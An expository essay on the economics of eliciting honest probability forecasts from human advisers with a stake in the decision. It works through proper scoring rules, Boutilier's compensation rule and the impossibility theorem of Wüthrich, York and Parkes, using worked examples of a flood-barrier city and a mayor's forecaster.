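# The limits of mechanism design for advice from advisers with a stake in the decision

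## The problem of an adviser with a stake in the decision

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that starts from a desired result and works back to rules that would produce it, assuming that everyone subject to those rules acts in their own interest. Its best-known application is auctions, but it also applies to advice. Ministers, investors and city councils act on probabilities supplied by other people, who often gain or lose from what happens next. A decision maker can pay an adviser for accuracy, which gives him a reason to tell the truth, but his interest in the decision may give him a reason to distort his advice. Economists use the theory to study how much of the second motive money can remove, and how much a decision maker can still learn when money cannot remove it or she has none to offer.

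### A city and its flood experts

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes illustrate the problem with a city government that must decide how much to spend on flood barriers. The city wants to know how likely an extreme flood is within the next five years, so it asks climate scientists. Some have ties to a construction company and want the city to spend more. Others want it to spend less because they own property that would lose value if a barrier were built nearby.

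Suppose there are 20 of these advisers (Wüthrich et al. call them "recommenders", and much of economics calls the decision maker the "principal"). Each adviser holds a *belief*, his private probability q that the flood will come, and sends the city a *report* r, which may or may not equal q. If the city knew every adviser's belief, it would set its spending by its *target decision function* f. Let f be 30 million dollars plus 100 million times the average belief. With an average belief of 0.4, the city would spend 70 million, and spending can range from 30 to 130 million.

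The city sees the advisers' reports, not their beliefs, so it cannot trust the result of applying f to them. It can choose a *mechanism*, which has two parts. A *decision rule*, F, turns the 20 reports into a sum to spend. A *payment rule* sets what each adviser receives after the five years, given the reports and whether the flood came. The *budget*, here 5 million dollars, is the most that the payments to all advisers can total, whatever happens.

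An adviser's *stake*, or competing incentive, is the number of dollars, c, that he gains for every dollar the city spends. A friend of the builders has a positive c, and a worried property owner has a negative one. If c is 0.001, an extra million dollars of public spending is worth 1,000 dollars to the adviser. His total payoff is his payment for advice plus c times the spending. This linear form is a simplification, since a homeowner probably cares more about where the barrier goes than about what it costs, but it lets one number describe the size of a stake. Each adviser knows his own stake, but the city doesn't know any of the advisers' stakes.

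What an adviser should report can depend on what he expects the others to report, so the theory predicts behaviour with an *equilibrium*: a set of strategies in which no adviser would gain by changing his own, given the others' strategies and what he knows. The measure of failure is *manipulation*, the gap between what the city spends in response to the reports and what f prescribes for the true beliefs. False reports do not count as manipulation if the city still spends the right amount, as it does when it uses the average report and the builders' friends exaggerate by exactly as much as the property owners understate.

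The room for manipulation depends on the *sensitivity* of f, which measures how strongly f responds to changes in the advisers' beliefs. If a city spends 80 million whatever anyone tells it, its target has zero sensitivity, so nobody can manipulate it, but the city also has no use for advice.

The decision rule F can differ from f. The city might discount very high reports because it expects exaggeration. Theorists can usually ignore such adjustments because of the revelation principle. Under this principle, any outcome that a mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by one that asks people for everything they privately know and makes honesty their best choice. In the flood case, "everything" would include an adviser's data, his view of what the data imply, his guesses about his colleagues' data, and his stake. Wüthrich and colleagues think it unrealistic to ask for all that.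 They have the city ask for one probability and allow F to be any function, which makes their negative results stronger because they hold for every F.

### Paying for accuracy

Even an adviser with no stake in the decision, who cares only about his fee, will lie under a badly chosen payment rule. The most natural rule, which pays him in proportion to the probability he gave to whatever then happened, has this flaw. If he believes the chance of a flood is 0.7, an honest report earns him 0.7 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3, an average of 0.58. Claiming to be certain of a flood earns him 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.7. As Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, anyone whose belief is above one half earns more on average by reporting 100%, and anyone whose belief is below one half by reporting zero.

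A *proper scoring rule* is a payment, based on a forecast and the outcome, that an adviser with no stake maximises in expectation by reporting his true belief. It is *strictly proper* if only the truth does so. The standard example is the quadratic rule. Write o for the outcome, 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it does not, and pay

k(o·r − r²/2),

where k is a positive amount of money that sets the scale. An adviser with belief q expects o to equal q on average, so he expects to receive k(q·r − r²/2). The slope of this expression in r is k(q − r). It is positive while the report is below the belief, negative once it is above, and zero only at r = q. Honesty is the unique best report.

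The same expression gives the price of a lie. At r = q the adviser expects k·q²/2. If he reports q + x instead, he expects

k(q(q + x) − (q + x)²/2) = k·q²/2 − k·x²/2.

A lie of size x costs the adviser k·x²/2 in expectation, whatever he believes and whichever direction he lies in.

In the flood example, the city can set k at one twelfth of a million dollars, about 83,300, and add k to every payment so that no adviser ever owes it money. This addition doesn't change incentives, because the adviser gets it whatever he reports. A report of 0.9 then earns about 124,600 dollars if the flood comes and 49,600 if it does not. No adviser can receive more than 125,000, so all 20 cost at most 2.5 million, well within the budget. An adviser who overstates his belief by 0.1 loses about 417 dollars in expected pay and raises the city's spending by 500,000. If he overstates it by 0.01, he loses about four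 dollars and raises spending by 50,000. His expected loss is proportional to the square of the overstatement, so he loses very little by telling a small lie. Wüthrich and his co-authors use this fact to prove that no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision when advisers have unknown stakes.

A different proper rule can make the penalty for lying largest where lying would do the most damage. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that all proper rules share one geometry. If we plot what an honest adviser expects to earn against his belief, we get a convex (upward-bending) curve, which for the quadratic rule is k·q²/2. Each possible report corresponds to a line that touches the curve at that report. An adviser who misreports expects to earn the height of the wrong line at his own belief, so he loses the gap between the line and the curve. Neyman explains the construction at length. The quadratic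 curve bends equally everywhere, so the penalty for a misreport of a given size is the same for every belief. A designer can instead choose a curve that bends sharply in the region where lies are most harmful and gently elsewhere.

All of this assumes that the adviser cares about his average payment and is indifferent to risk. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example where he is averse to risk. An analyst thinks a project will succeed with probability 0.75, and a quadratic rule pays him up to 100. If he reports 0.75, he receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which he expects to average 81.25. If he reports 0.5, he receives 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5, and the investor who hired him learns nothing, even though he has no stake in her decision. Liu and Saona also note that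 a rule can make honesty optimal and still pay too little to cover the cost of the research. Work on advisers with a stake in the decision mostly leaves out both problems, and Wüthrich and his co-authors assume that payoffs are linear in money.

### Which problem the decision maker faces

Results about interested advisers often seem contradictory because they rest on different assumptions. An important one is whether the decision maker knows the adviser's stake. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a small-town mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and rent a banquet hall if it is likely. She asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the owner of the hall. If she knows what the booking is worth to him, she can remove his motive to lie by taking that amount off his fee whenever she rents the hall. If she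 has to guess, any error leaves him with some motive to lie. In the flood example, the city has to guess the stakes of 20 advisers.

The source of the stake also matters. A scientist who owns a house on the seafront has an *intrinsic* stake, and no rule the city writes will make him indifferent to the price of his house. A scientist without one may still acquire a stake through a *bribe*, if a construction company promises him a share of its gains from each dollar the city spends. The city can't tell the two scientists apart when they report. But the company offers a bribe only if it expects to profit, so a payment rule that makes advisers expensive to bribe can leave it with no reason to try. A positive result is therefore possible for bribery that isn't possible for intrinsic stakes.

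A scoring rule needs an outcome to score. In the flood example, the city will learn whether the event occurred whatever it builds, provided that it defines the event as a storm surge above a certain height and not as water in the streets, which a good barrier would prevent. Many decisions lack this feature. Wüthrich and colleagues mention a carmaker that asks whether a new electric model would sell. If the forecasts are pessimistic, the firm never builds the car and never learns whether they were right, so a pessimist runs no risk of a bad score. In other cases, such as a forecast of warming over the whole century, the outcome comes too late to be useful. Neyman describes two schemes for such cases, the Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction, which both score each person's answer against other people's answers. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no version of peer prediction that handles competing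 incentives.

The listener may not pay the adviser at all. A legislator who hears from an industry association does not pay it according to how its advice turns out, and in many settings such a payment would be illegal or improper. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send, cannot be verified, and earn no payment. The listener can only choose how to respond to them, and how much she can learn depends on how closely the adviser's interests match hers.

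### How the question developed

The study of honest forecasting began with weather forecasters gaming their evaluations. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau (1950) complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect one's score than to work out the weather. He proposed that they state probabilities and be scored by squared error, from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. In his example, ten real forecasts of rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. When Brier's score for a yes-or-no event is turned into a payment, it is the quadratic rule above, apart from scale and a term that the forecaster cannot affect. Brier believed that his scheme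 "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way", which is true if the forecaster cares only about his score.

It took decades for anyone to formally analyze the weakness in that condition. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler argued in 1988 that outside stakes can make it impossible to separate a person's stated probability from what he wants to happen. Robin Hanson later proposed *decision markets*, in which traders bet on what would follow from each policy, and his proposal led to research on how to score forecasts that a decision maker then acts on. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published the first explicit formal model of this problem in 2010, but the experts in their model still cared only about their scores.

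Boutilier added the missing interest by modelling experts who care which decision is made, and he believed his scoring rules were the first to keep such experts honest. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2024, since revised) write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first paper on information elicitation to formalise the problem of interested advisers whose reports inform a decision. That claim is wrong as worded, because Boutilier's paper is more than a decade older and formalises the problem, including the case where the decision maker is unsure of the expert's interests. The later paper adds a limit that applies to every mechanism with a finite budget, and it also covers bribery and several advisers reporting at once.

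*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026), the newest work, returns to a single adviser and names Boutilier's model as the closest to its own. It considers a manager who privately values expanding her division and privately knows how strong demand is likely to be. If the firm asks only for her forecast, and managers with two different stakes could each hold any belief, the firm can keep them all exactly honest only by ignoring the forecast when it decides. If the firm also asks for her stake, its decision can respond to what she knows, though the firm may have to pay extra, and the model puts no cap on the payments.

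## Why no payment scheme can guarantee honest advice

### One adviser and a small lie

An example with a single adviser is enough to show why payments fall short. Suppose a decision maker pays him by the quadratic rule with k at 100 dollars, so that overstating his belief by x costs him 50x² dollars in expected pay. Her spending rises linearly with the probability he reports, and is 1,000 dollars higher if he reports 1 than if he reports 0. His stake is 1%, so he gains one cent for every dollar she spends. Overstating by x therefore raises her spending by 1,000x dollars, which is worth 10x dollars to him.

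His net gain from the lie is 10x − 50x². The slope of this expression is 10 − 100x, so he goes on gaining until x reaches 0.10. He overstates his belief by that much, and she spends 100 dollars too much. The lie brings him a dollar through the decision and costs him 50 cents in pay. (If his belief is already above 0.90, he runs out of room and reports 1.)

If she raises k to 1,000 dollars, his best lie shrinks to 0.01 and the error to 10 dollars. If she raises k to a million dollars, the error is one cent. In general, if his stake is c and the decision rises by s for each unit of his report, he overstates by cs/k and the decision is off by cs²/k, which is above zero for every finite k. The slope s is squared because a steeper decision gives him a reason to tell a bigger lie and also makes a lie of any given size move the decision further.

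Much the same holds for any smooth proper rule, not just the quadratic one. The adviser's expected pay peaks when he reports honestly, and a smooth curve is flat at its peak, so a very small lie costs him almost nothing. His gain from influencing the decision is not flat there. Wüthrich and colleagues describe a small zone around the true belief in which this outside incentive is steeper than the penalty. They contrast this with bribery in elections, where a briber has to flip enough votes to change the winner. An adviser on a spending decision can always shift it a little.

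If the decision maker knew that the adviser had a 1% stake, she could subtract 0.10 from his report. But if he has no stake, he reports honestly, and her correction makes the decision wrong by 100 dollars.

Yes-or-no decisions are different. Suppose she approves a project when his report is at least 0.50, and approval is worth 8 dollars to him. If his belief is x below the threshold, he has to overstate it by x to win approval, which costs him kx²/2. With k at 100 dollars, he does so whenever 50x² is less than 8, or when his belief is between 0.10 and 0.50. With k at 10,000 dollars, he lies only if his belief is within 0.04 of the threshold. Raising the pay a hundredfold therefore narrows the range of beliefs for which he lies only tenfold. If his belief is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, she still approves a project she should reject 4% of the time. Even the cheapest version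 of the rule can require her to pay him 5,000 dollars to counter a stake of 8 dollars.

If she rounds his report to the nearest tenth before setting her spending, an overstatement of 0.01 usually changes nothing, but one that crosses any of the ten rounding thresholds raises her spending by 100 dollars and earns him one dollar. With k at 20,000 dollars, he lies whenever his belief is less than 0.01 below a threshold, which covers about a tenth of all possible beliefs. Each of these lies costs her 100 dollars, whereas without rounding the same k would leave an error of 50 cents at nearly every belief. Rounding also puts her spending up to 50 dollars away from her target even when he is honest.

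### Measuring how much there is to manipulate

A designer with several advisers has more freedom than these examples use. She could choose a decision rule that responds to only a few advisers at any given set of reports, and a payment rule that spends the whole budget on those few. Either rule could jump as the reports change. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no such combination eliminates the error. Their proof requires a measure of how strongly the target decision function f responds to beliefs that works even where f jumps and has no slope.

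Λ(m, δ) is defined using a random walk. The walk begins with a choice of m advisers, a starting belief for every adviser, and a shift of at most δ, up or down, for each of the m. The starting beliefs and the shifts may be random. The shifts are then applied one adviser at a time, in random order, and the sizes of the resulting changes in the target decision are added up, counting falls as well as rises. Λ(m, δ) is the largest expected total over all such choices. In the flood example, with its 20 advisers, shifting one adviser's belief by δ changes spending by 5δ million dollars, so Λ(m, δ) is 5mδ million dollars.

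The *sensitivity* of f is then

Δ = the maximum, over m and δ, of Λ(m, δ)² / (δ · m · log(3m)),

where the logarithm is the natural one. For a single adviser and a decision that rises steadily by s, this comes to s²/log 3, which contains the same s² as the error cs²/k. For the flood city the maximum is at m = 20 and δ = 1, and Δ is about 122 when money is in millions of dollars. Sensitivity is zero only if the target ignores what the advisers believe.

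A target can be sensitive even if it is steep only over a limited range of beliefs. If each of m advisers moves the target by at least L per unit of belief, always in the same direction, while their beliefs stay within σ of some central point, then its sensitivity Δ is at least mσL²/log(3m). For example, if the city adjusted its spending at the old rate only while beliefs lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and kept it fixed outside that range, the sensitivity would still be at least 12.

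### The theorem

Write Q for the advisers' true beliefs and R for their reports. Let β be the budget. Let γ be a limit on the advisers' stakes, added together without regard to sign, so that a gain of one cent per dollar and a loss of one cent per dollar count as two cents. Theorem 1 of Wüthrich, York and Parkes runs as follows. Take any target f, any finite budget β and any γ above zero. For every mechanism within the budget, there are beliefs and stakes, with the stakes inside the limit γ, such that in every equilibrium

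|F(R) − f(Q)| ≥ (1/16) · max Λ(m, δ)² / (m · δ · (β/γ) · log(3m) + m · Λ(m, δ)),

where the maximum is again over m and δ. If Δ is finite and the stakes are small, the right-hand side is approximately

γΔ / (16β).

The guaranteed error is proportional to the stakes and the sensitivity and inversely proportional to the budget, so no finite budget brings it to zero.

The bound can be small in practice. If each of the 20 flood advisers has a stake of a tenth of a cent per dollar, so that γ is 0.02, and the budget stays at 5 million dollars, the exact formula gives about 28,000 dollars, on a decision that is never below 30 million dollars. But this is a lower bound on the worst case, so the city has no guarantee of doing that well.

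The single-adviser case shows how loose the lower bound can be. With a budget of 100 dollars, a stake of 1% and a decision that rises by 1,000 dollars, the formula gives an error of at least 5.20 dollars. If the designer sets the quadratic rule so that payments run from 0 to 100 dollars, k can be as high as 200, which makes the error cs²/k 50 dollars. The best mechanism for this case therefore has a worst-case error between 5.20 and 50 dollars.

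### How the proof works

The proof depends on how the cost of a large lie changes when someone divides it into small ones. The easiest case is again a single adviser with a budget of 100 dollars, and we first assume that the decision rule F equals the target f.

For any report, consider the adviser's *bet*: what he receives if the event happens minus what he receives if it does not. Take two beliefs, x and a higher one y. Suppose someone who believes x reports y, and someone who believes y reports x. The expected pay that the two of them lose, added together, is

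(y − x) · (bet at y − bet at x).

This holds for every scoring rule on a yes-or-no event, because expected pay for a given report is linear in the adviser's belief, and the bet is the slope. Payments lie between 0 and 100 dollars, so the bet lies between −100 and 100. Swapping the reports 0 and 1 therefore costs the pair at most 200 dollars.

We can now cut the distance from 0 to 1 into J equal steps and do the same for each pair of neighbouring points. The changes in the bet still add up to at most 200, but each is now multiplied by a distance of 1/J, so all the small swaps together cost at most 200/J dollars. However many steps there are, the decision still rises by 1,000 dollars in total between 0 and 1, and that rise is worth 10 dollars to the adviser.

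Over the 40 steps, the small lies cost at most 5 dollars in total and bring in 10, leaving a surplus of at least 5 dollars, so at least one step has a surplus of 12.5 cents or more. If the adviser's true belief is at the start of that step, he gains at least 12.5 cents by reporting the end of the step instead, and his best report gains him at least as much. Since an honest report maximises his pay, this gain must come through the decision. At one cent per dollar, his best report must therefore raise the decision at least 12.50 dollars above what an honest report would produce.

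With several advisers the designer has another defence. Payments to one adviser may depend on what the others report, so she can move the budget around and pay heavily whoever has the most influence at the moment. If she could always have the full budget behind the adviser whose belief is about to shift, a walk through m advisers would meet m full budgets. The random order of the walk prevents this. When j of the advisers have yet to move, each of them is equally likely to be next. Their payments add up to at most β, so the next to move is paid at most β/j on average. Over the whole walk these averages add up to at most

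β · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m).

A similar count applies to what each adviser receives just after moving. For 20 advisers, the sum in brackets is about 3.6, so the budget is counted about 3.6 times rather than 20. The theorem replaces this sum with log(3m), which is slightly larger and more convenient.

At some point on the walk, then, an adviser can change the decision by a large amount relative to the payment he risks. Wüthrich and colleagues divide that adviser's shift into small lies, as before, until one is profitable. They give him the entire stake γ and everyone else none. Because the others have no stake in the decision and are paid by strictly proper rules, they report honestly in any equilibrium, and only his choice of report remains to be analyzed.

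The designer can still choose an F that differs from f, for example one that is less steep, so that lies have less effect. But the advisers may have no stakes, in which case they report honestly and the decision is wrong by exactly the difference between F and f. Call the largest such difference e. If e is large, the mechanism fails even with honest advisers. If e is small, F moves almost as much as f along the walk, so it is almost as easy to manipulate, and the difference between the two rules can cancel at most e of the resulting error. The designer can therefore divide the error between design and manipulation but can't remove it. This division explains some of the gap between the 12.50 dollars above and the theorem's 5.20, and the looser estimates needed to cover every case explain the rest.

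### Decisions that jump

Money has even less effect when the target jumps. Wüthrich and colleagues give the example of a bridge that a city wants only if it has at least a 0.8 chance of avoiding a cost overrun. They show that if a target has a jump of size d, every mechanism has a worst-case error of at least d/16, for any positive γ and any finite budget.

This follows from the formula, in which the budget appears only in a term multiplied by δ. That term vanishes as δ goes to zero, leaving Λ/16. However small δ is, one adviser whose belief is just short of the jump can move the decision across it, so Λ(1, δ) stays at d or more and the remaining term is at least d/16. An adviser close enough to the threshold loses as little pay as we like by lying, while his gain from crossing it does not change. More money narrows the range of beliefs for which he lies, as it did in the 8-dollar example,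 but when he does lie the city still gets the whole decision wrong.

The city might replace the sharp cutoff at 0.8 with a lottery in which the chance of building rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the report goes from 0.75 to 0.85. Wüthrich and colleagues allow for this, since the action in their model can be the probability of a yes-or-no decision. The target chance is 0 just below 0.8 and 1 just above it, but the lottery gives about one half on both sides. Near 0.8, the city is therefore off by about half the jump even if everyone is honest. Where the target jumps by d, any continuous rule must be off by about d/2 or more on at least one side, because its own values on the two sides are nearly equal. The fraction 1/16 is therefore far from tight for continuous rules. Wüthrich and colleagues accept a weaker number so that their proof also covers discontinuous rules.

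### What the theorem assumes

The finite budget affects the size of the error, but removing it would not make exact honesty possible. Cowgill proves this for one adviser and a yes-or-no action, with no cap on payments and no requirement that they be strictly proper. In the example of a manager who forecasts demand and privately wants her division to expand, suppose two managers have the same belief but different stakes. The firm asks only for the belief, so if both are honest, it offers them the same chance of expansion and the same payments. If the belief changes slightly, each manager's expected payoff changes at a rate equal to the bet in her payments, because when honesty is optimal, a small change in her report has no further effect on her payoff. Both have the same bet, so the gap between their payoffs stays constant. That gap equals the difference between their stakes multiplied by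 the chance of expansion, so the chance of expansion must be the same at every belief, however close the two stakes are.

Cowgill's firm can get honest reports and a responsive decision if it asks the manager for her stake as well as her belief, but it doesn't then get the decision it would make on her belief alone. In the simplest version, expansion earns the firm 1 if demand is high and loses it 1 if demand is low, and the manager values expansion at somewhere between 0 and 1. If the firm knew her belief and considered only this return, it would expand when she thought high demand more likely than not. Under the contract Cowgill derives, the firm expands whenever her belief and her stake add up to at least 1, and it charges her 1 if it expands and demand turns out low. If she puts the chance of high demand at only 0.2 but values expansion at 0.9, the firm expands, expecting to lose 0.6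 on the expansion and collect 0.8 from her in fees.

A manager will report her stake honestly only if the firm's decision depends on her report. If the report affected only her payments, she would name whichever stake paid best. Managers with the same beliefs would then face the same choice of payments whatever their true stakes, and the firm would have the same problem as when it asks for only one number. Asking about the stake as well can be profitable, as it is here, but it does not produce the target decision when the target depends on beliefs alone.

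Wüthrich and colleagues also require strictly proper payments, because they want the mechanism to give advisers who may have no stake a reason to be honest. In an earlier version of the paper, they call it natural to ask for truthfulness in that case. The requirement excludes some mechanisms. If the decision maker knew that her adviser gained one cent per dollar, she could use a payment rule that makes him honest but is improper for a disinterested adviser. Boutilier's scheme for cancelling a known stake works in this way. The same payments would make an adviser without a stake lie in the opposite direction. Since she doesn't know which kind of adviser she has hired, the restriction seems reasonable, and Cowgill's result suggests that it makes little difference to whether exact honesty is achievable.

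The model also assumes that advisers are indifferent to risk, and the theorem's formula does not apply unchanged to the cautious advisers whom Liu and Saona study. The basic reasoning mostly still applies, because if a smooth payment rule makes honesty optimal for a cautious adviser, his loss from a tiny lie is still negligible compared with his gain from influencing the decision.

A more important limit is that the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that for each mechanism, some combination of beliefs and stakes leads to an error of the stated size. In the combination that the proof constructs, one adviser holds all of the stake, and the advisers know one another's beliefs and stakes. Other combinations may produce no error, for example when the advisers have no stakes, when their exaggerations offset one another, or when the one who wants more spending is already certain of a flood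 and cannot overstate its probability. With a yes-or-no decision and a high k, most beliefs are too far from the threshold for an adviser to gain by lying. A decision maker who cares about her average error, and has some idea of what her advisers are likely to believe, may find a modest budget good enough, though she cannot have a guarantee that holds for all beliefs and stakes.

The words "in every equilibrium" leave a technical gap, because a statement about every equilibrium is trivially true when a game has none. This can happen because discontinuous rules are allowed. Suppose the decision maker approves a project only if the report is strictly above 0.50, and an adviser who believes 0.45 wants approval. He would like to send the lowest report above 0.50, but there isn't one, because 0.501 is better for him than 0.51, 0.5001 is better still, and so on. He therefore has no best report,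 and the game has no equilibrium.

The lack of a best report doesn't help the designer, however. The adviser will still report slightly above 0.50 and get his approval. If reports were limited to two decimal places, he would have a best report and would choose it, 0.51. More generally, if an adviser with a stake of one cent per dollar settles for a report that earns him within a tenth of a cent of the most he could get, the guaranteed error falls by at most 10 cents.

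Finally, a decision maker can keep advisers honest by ignoring their reports, but she will miss her target if it depends on what they believe. If the flood city always spent 80 million dollars, it would miss its target by up to 50 million.

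## How far payments can limit misreporting

No finite budget guarantees exact honesty when advisers have unknown stakes, but a decision maker may accept small lies. How small she can make them depends first on what she knows about the stakes. If she knows them exactly, she can remove the motive to lie. If she knows them roughly, the size of the lies depends on how wrong her estimate may be, not on how large the stakes are. If she knows nothing about them, she can only make lies expensive, and a limited budget is best spent where a lie would change the decision most.

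### Stakes she knows exactly

A decision maker who knows what each decision is worth to her adviser can pay him an ordinary proper score and deduct his benefit from the decision she takes. For a yes-or-no event, Boutilier's *compensation rule* pays

C(r, o) = G(r) + G′(r)·(o − r) − b(d, o).

r is the report, o is the outcome, d is the decision she takes on that report, and b(d, o) is the adviser's gain from that decision. G is a convex curve that gives an honest adviser's expected total payoff at each belief, and G′ is its slope. The first two terms form a proper scoring rule. If G(r) is k·r²/2, they equal the quadratic rule k(o·r − r²/2). The fee subtracts the b that the adviser gains through the decision, so only the score affects his choice of report. Conversely, Boutilier also proves that any fee that keeps this adviser honest at every belief has this form for some convex G.

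In his example of the small-town mayor, suppose rain on a ceremony in the park would cost her 5,000 dollars and renting the banquet hall costs 2,000. She then rents the hall if the chance of rain is at least 0.4. The forecaster gains 200 dollars if she does. Under a quadratic rule with k = 1,000, even a forecaster who is sure of sunshine loses only 80 dollars by reporting 0.4, so the mayor always ends up renting the hall. If she deducts 200 dollars from his fee whenever she rents the hall, he does best by reporting what he believes.

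After the deduction, however, a forecaster who believes 0.4 expects to owe the mayor 120 dollars, because his expected score is only 80. Boutilier adds conditions under which an adviser will take part. *Weak participation* requires that an honest adviser never expects a negative fee, so G must be at least as high, at every belief, as his benefit from the decision she would take. The mayor can meet this condition by adding 120 dollars to every fee. But a forecaster who is sure of sunshine then expects only 120 dollars for saying so, and he would rather keep quiet if he thinks she will rent the hall without his advice. *Strong participation* requires G to be at least as high as his benefit from the decision he likes best, so she has to add 200 dollars instead.

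Strong participation can cost as much as the largest difference between what two decisions are worth to the adviser. It costs nothing if the adviser would always make the same choice as the decision maker. In the published version of his paper, Boutilier argues that the cost is often modest in organisations, because employees' incentives broadly follow the firm's and outside consultants have little stake in any one decision. A consultant who hopes to win the contract for the project he recommends is an exception. The decision maker can also save money by ruling out in advance an option that matters a lot to the adviser but little to her.

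The mayor doesn't have to reveal how she will decide. She can announce the score and promise to deduct from the forecaster's payment whatever he gains from her decision, provided that he can check afterwards what she did. Secrecy without the deduction is a weaker remedy, because a forecaster with a fair idea of where her hidden threshold lies will still distort his report when his belief is just below it.

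Compensation becomes more expensive with several experts. In a *market scoring rule*, experts take turns revising a single forecast. Each pays the score of the expert before him and collects his own, so the decision maker pays only the last score. Suppose the forecast of rain stands at 0.5, and the next expert believes it should be 0.3 but would also gain 200 dollars from the hall. With k at 1,000, he earns 20 dollars in expectation by correcting the forecast and 200 by leaving it alone. Boutilier sketches this case and concludes that the decision maker has to subsidise each expert separately, so her cost grows in proportion to their number, even if they all have the same stake.

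### Stakes she knows roughly

Suppose instead that the decision-maker can place the adviser's benefit from each decision within a range of width δ, and that she deducts an estimate within that range from his payment. She may deduct up to δ too little for the decision he wants and up to δ too much for the one that an honest report would produce, so he can gain at most 2δ by lying. If she always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint, the two errors add up to at most δ, and the most he can gain falls to δ.

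This limits the size of the lie. Boutilier calls G strongly convex with factor m if it bends at least as sharply everywhere as a quadratic curve with k equal to m. A lie of size x then costs the adviser at least m·x²/2. He will not pay more than 2δ for it, so

x ≤ √(4δ/m),

or √(2δ/m) if she uses the same point in every range. The size of his stake has dropped out, and only her uncertainty about it remains. If the mayor knows the value of the booking to within 20 dollars and k is 1,000, the lie is at most 0.28, or 0.2 with the midpoint. With no deduction at all, a motive of 200 dollars could support a lie of 0.63. Because of the square root, she has to quadruple k to halve the limit.

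Boutilier also limits how much money the mayor loses because of the lie. A forecast that is 0.2 too high makes her rent the hall by mistake only when the true chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.2, the park has an expected cost of 1,000 dollars and the hall costs 2,000, so she loses at most 1,000. She loses less as the chance approaches 0.4, the threshold at which she is indifferent. This is consistent with the finding that no budget reduces the worst-case error when a target jumps, because the two results measure different things. Wüthrich and colleagues measure the error in the action, which is equally large whenever the mayor rents the hall by mistake, however close the true chance is to the threshold. Boutilier measures the money she loses, which shrinks as k rises.

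The limit shrinks slowly as k grows, though. To bring it down from 1,000 dollars to 100, the mayor must set k to 100,000, and even the cheapest version of that rule may have to pay the forecaster 50,000 dollars for advice on a 2,000-dollar booking. Most of this money is wasted on penalising lies that don't change her decision. For example, a forecaster who reports 0.8 when he believes 0.7 does her no harm. Boutilier therefore recommends bending the curve sharply only near the beliefs at which her decision changes, and most sharply where the wrong decision would cost her the most.

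The forecaster's advice is worth a lot to the mayor in this example. Suppose she pays him 600 dollars if it rains and he reported at least 0.4, 400 dollars if it stays dry and he reported less, and nothing otherwise (apart from the deduction for the hall). If he believes the chance of rain is exactly 0.4, either report earns him an expected 240 dollars. If his belief is below 0.4 by x, a report on the wrong side of the threshold earns him an expected 1,000x dollars less than one on the right side. A forecaster with an uncompensated motive to lie worth 20 dollars therefore lies only if his belief is within 0.02 of the threshold, and the mayor loses at most 100 dollars. This gives her the same protection as before, but her largest payment for accuracy is 600 dollars instead of 50,000.

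Every report on the same side of 0.4 earns the same fee, so the forecaster has no incentive to reveal whether he believes 0.5 or 0.9. Adding a small quadratic payment would give him one. Misreporting is harder to prevent when a decision has many thresholds, because the designer has to divide the same budget among them.

### A penalty that cannot hold everywhere

Boutilier states several of his results for a stronger kind of penalty. He calls G *m-robust* if every lie of size x costs the adviser at least m·x, rather than an amount proportional to x². The adviser's most profitable lie would then have size at most 2δ/m. Where a decision responds smoothly to reports, the adviser's gain from a small lie is also proportional to its size. If an m-robust rule existed with a large enough m, it would therefore make every lie unprofitable, even with unknown stakes.

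No scoring rule with finite payments can make the loss from misreporting at least m times the size of the misreport at every belief. As in the proof of the impossibility theorem, if two people with beliefs x and a higher y swap reports, their combined loss is (y − x) times the difference between their bets. If each loses at least m(y − x), the bet at y must exceed the bet at x by at least 2m, however close the two beliefs are. With a budget of 600 dollars, the bet can only range from −600 to 600, so if m is 50, the rule can allow at most 13 different reports between 0 and 1. The curve G would need a kink at every belief, but a convex curve has at most countably many.

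The bounds that assume m-robustness at every belief therefore apply to no actual rule. The square-root bounds are unaffected, and so is the advice about thresholds, at least for a yes-or-no event, because a finite number of decisions has a finite number of thresholds and the designer can put a kink at each. The mayor's 600-dollar rule has exactly one kink. With three or more possible outcomes, the boundary between two decisions is a line or a surface and contains infinitely many beliefs. Boutilier's local condition then fails for the same reason as the global one, and he would have to restate it to cover only lies that cross the boundary.

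### Whether randomising restores honesty

Boutilier also suggests that a decision maker could get fully honest reports by giving up some control over her decision. Under a *softmax* policy, she chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is its expected value to her and λ sets how strongly she favours the better option. Her behaviour then changes gradually with the report instead of jumping at a threshold. Boutilier says a sufficiently convex G would outweigh the adviser's gradual gain and induce him to tell the truth. Boutilier leaves the analysis to a later version, and the published paper repeats the point without a proof.

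The remark is wrong if it means that an adviser with an unknown stake will be exactly honest. Even when the decision changes gradually, he still gains from a small enough lie under a smooth scoring rule, as he did in the spending case. Suppose the mayor rents the hall with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the report goes from 0.3 to 0.5. A forecaster with 20 dollars of uncompensated motive then gains 100 dollars per unit of exaggeration. With k at 10,000, he overstates by 0.01, which raises the chance that the mayor rents the hall by five percentage points.

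The impossibility theorem of Wüthrich and colleagues covers random decisions but not fees with a deduction for the hall. Such fees would make a disinterested adviser lie. Cowgill's theorem covers both random decisions and these fees.

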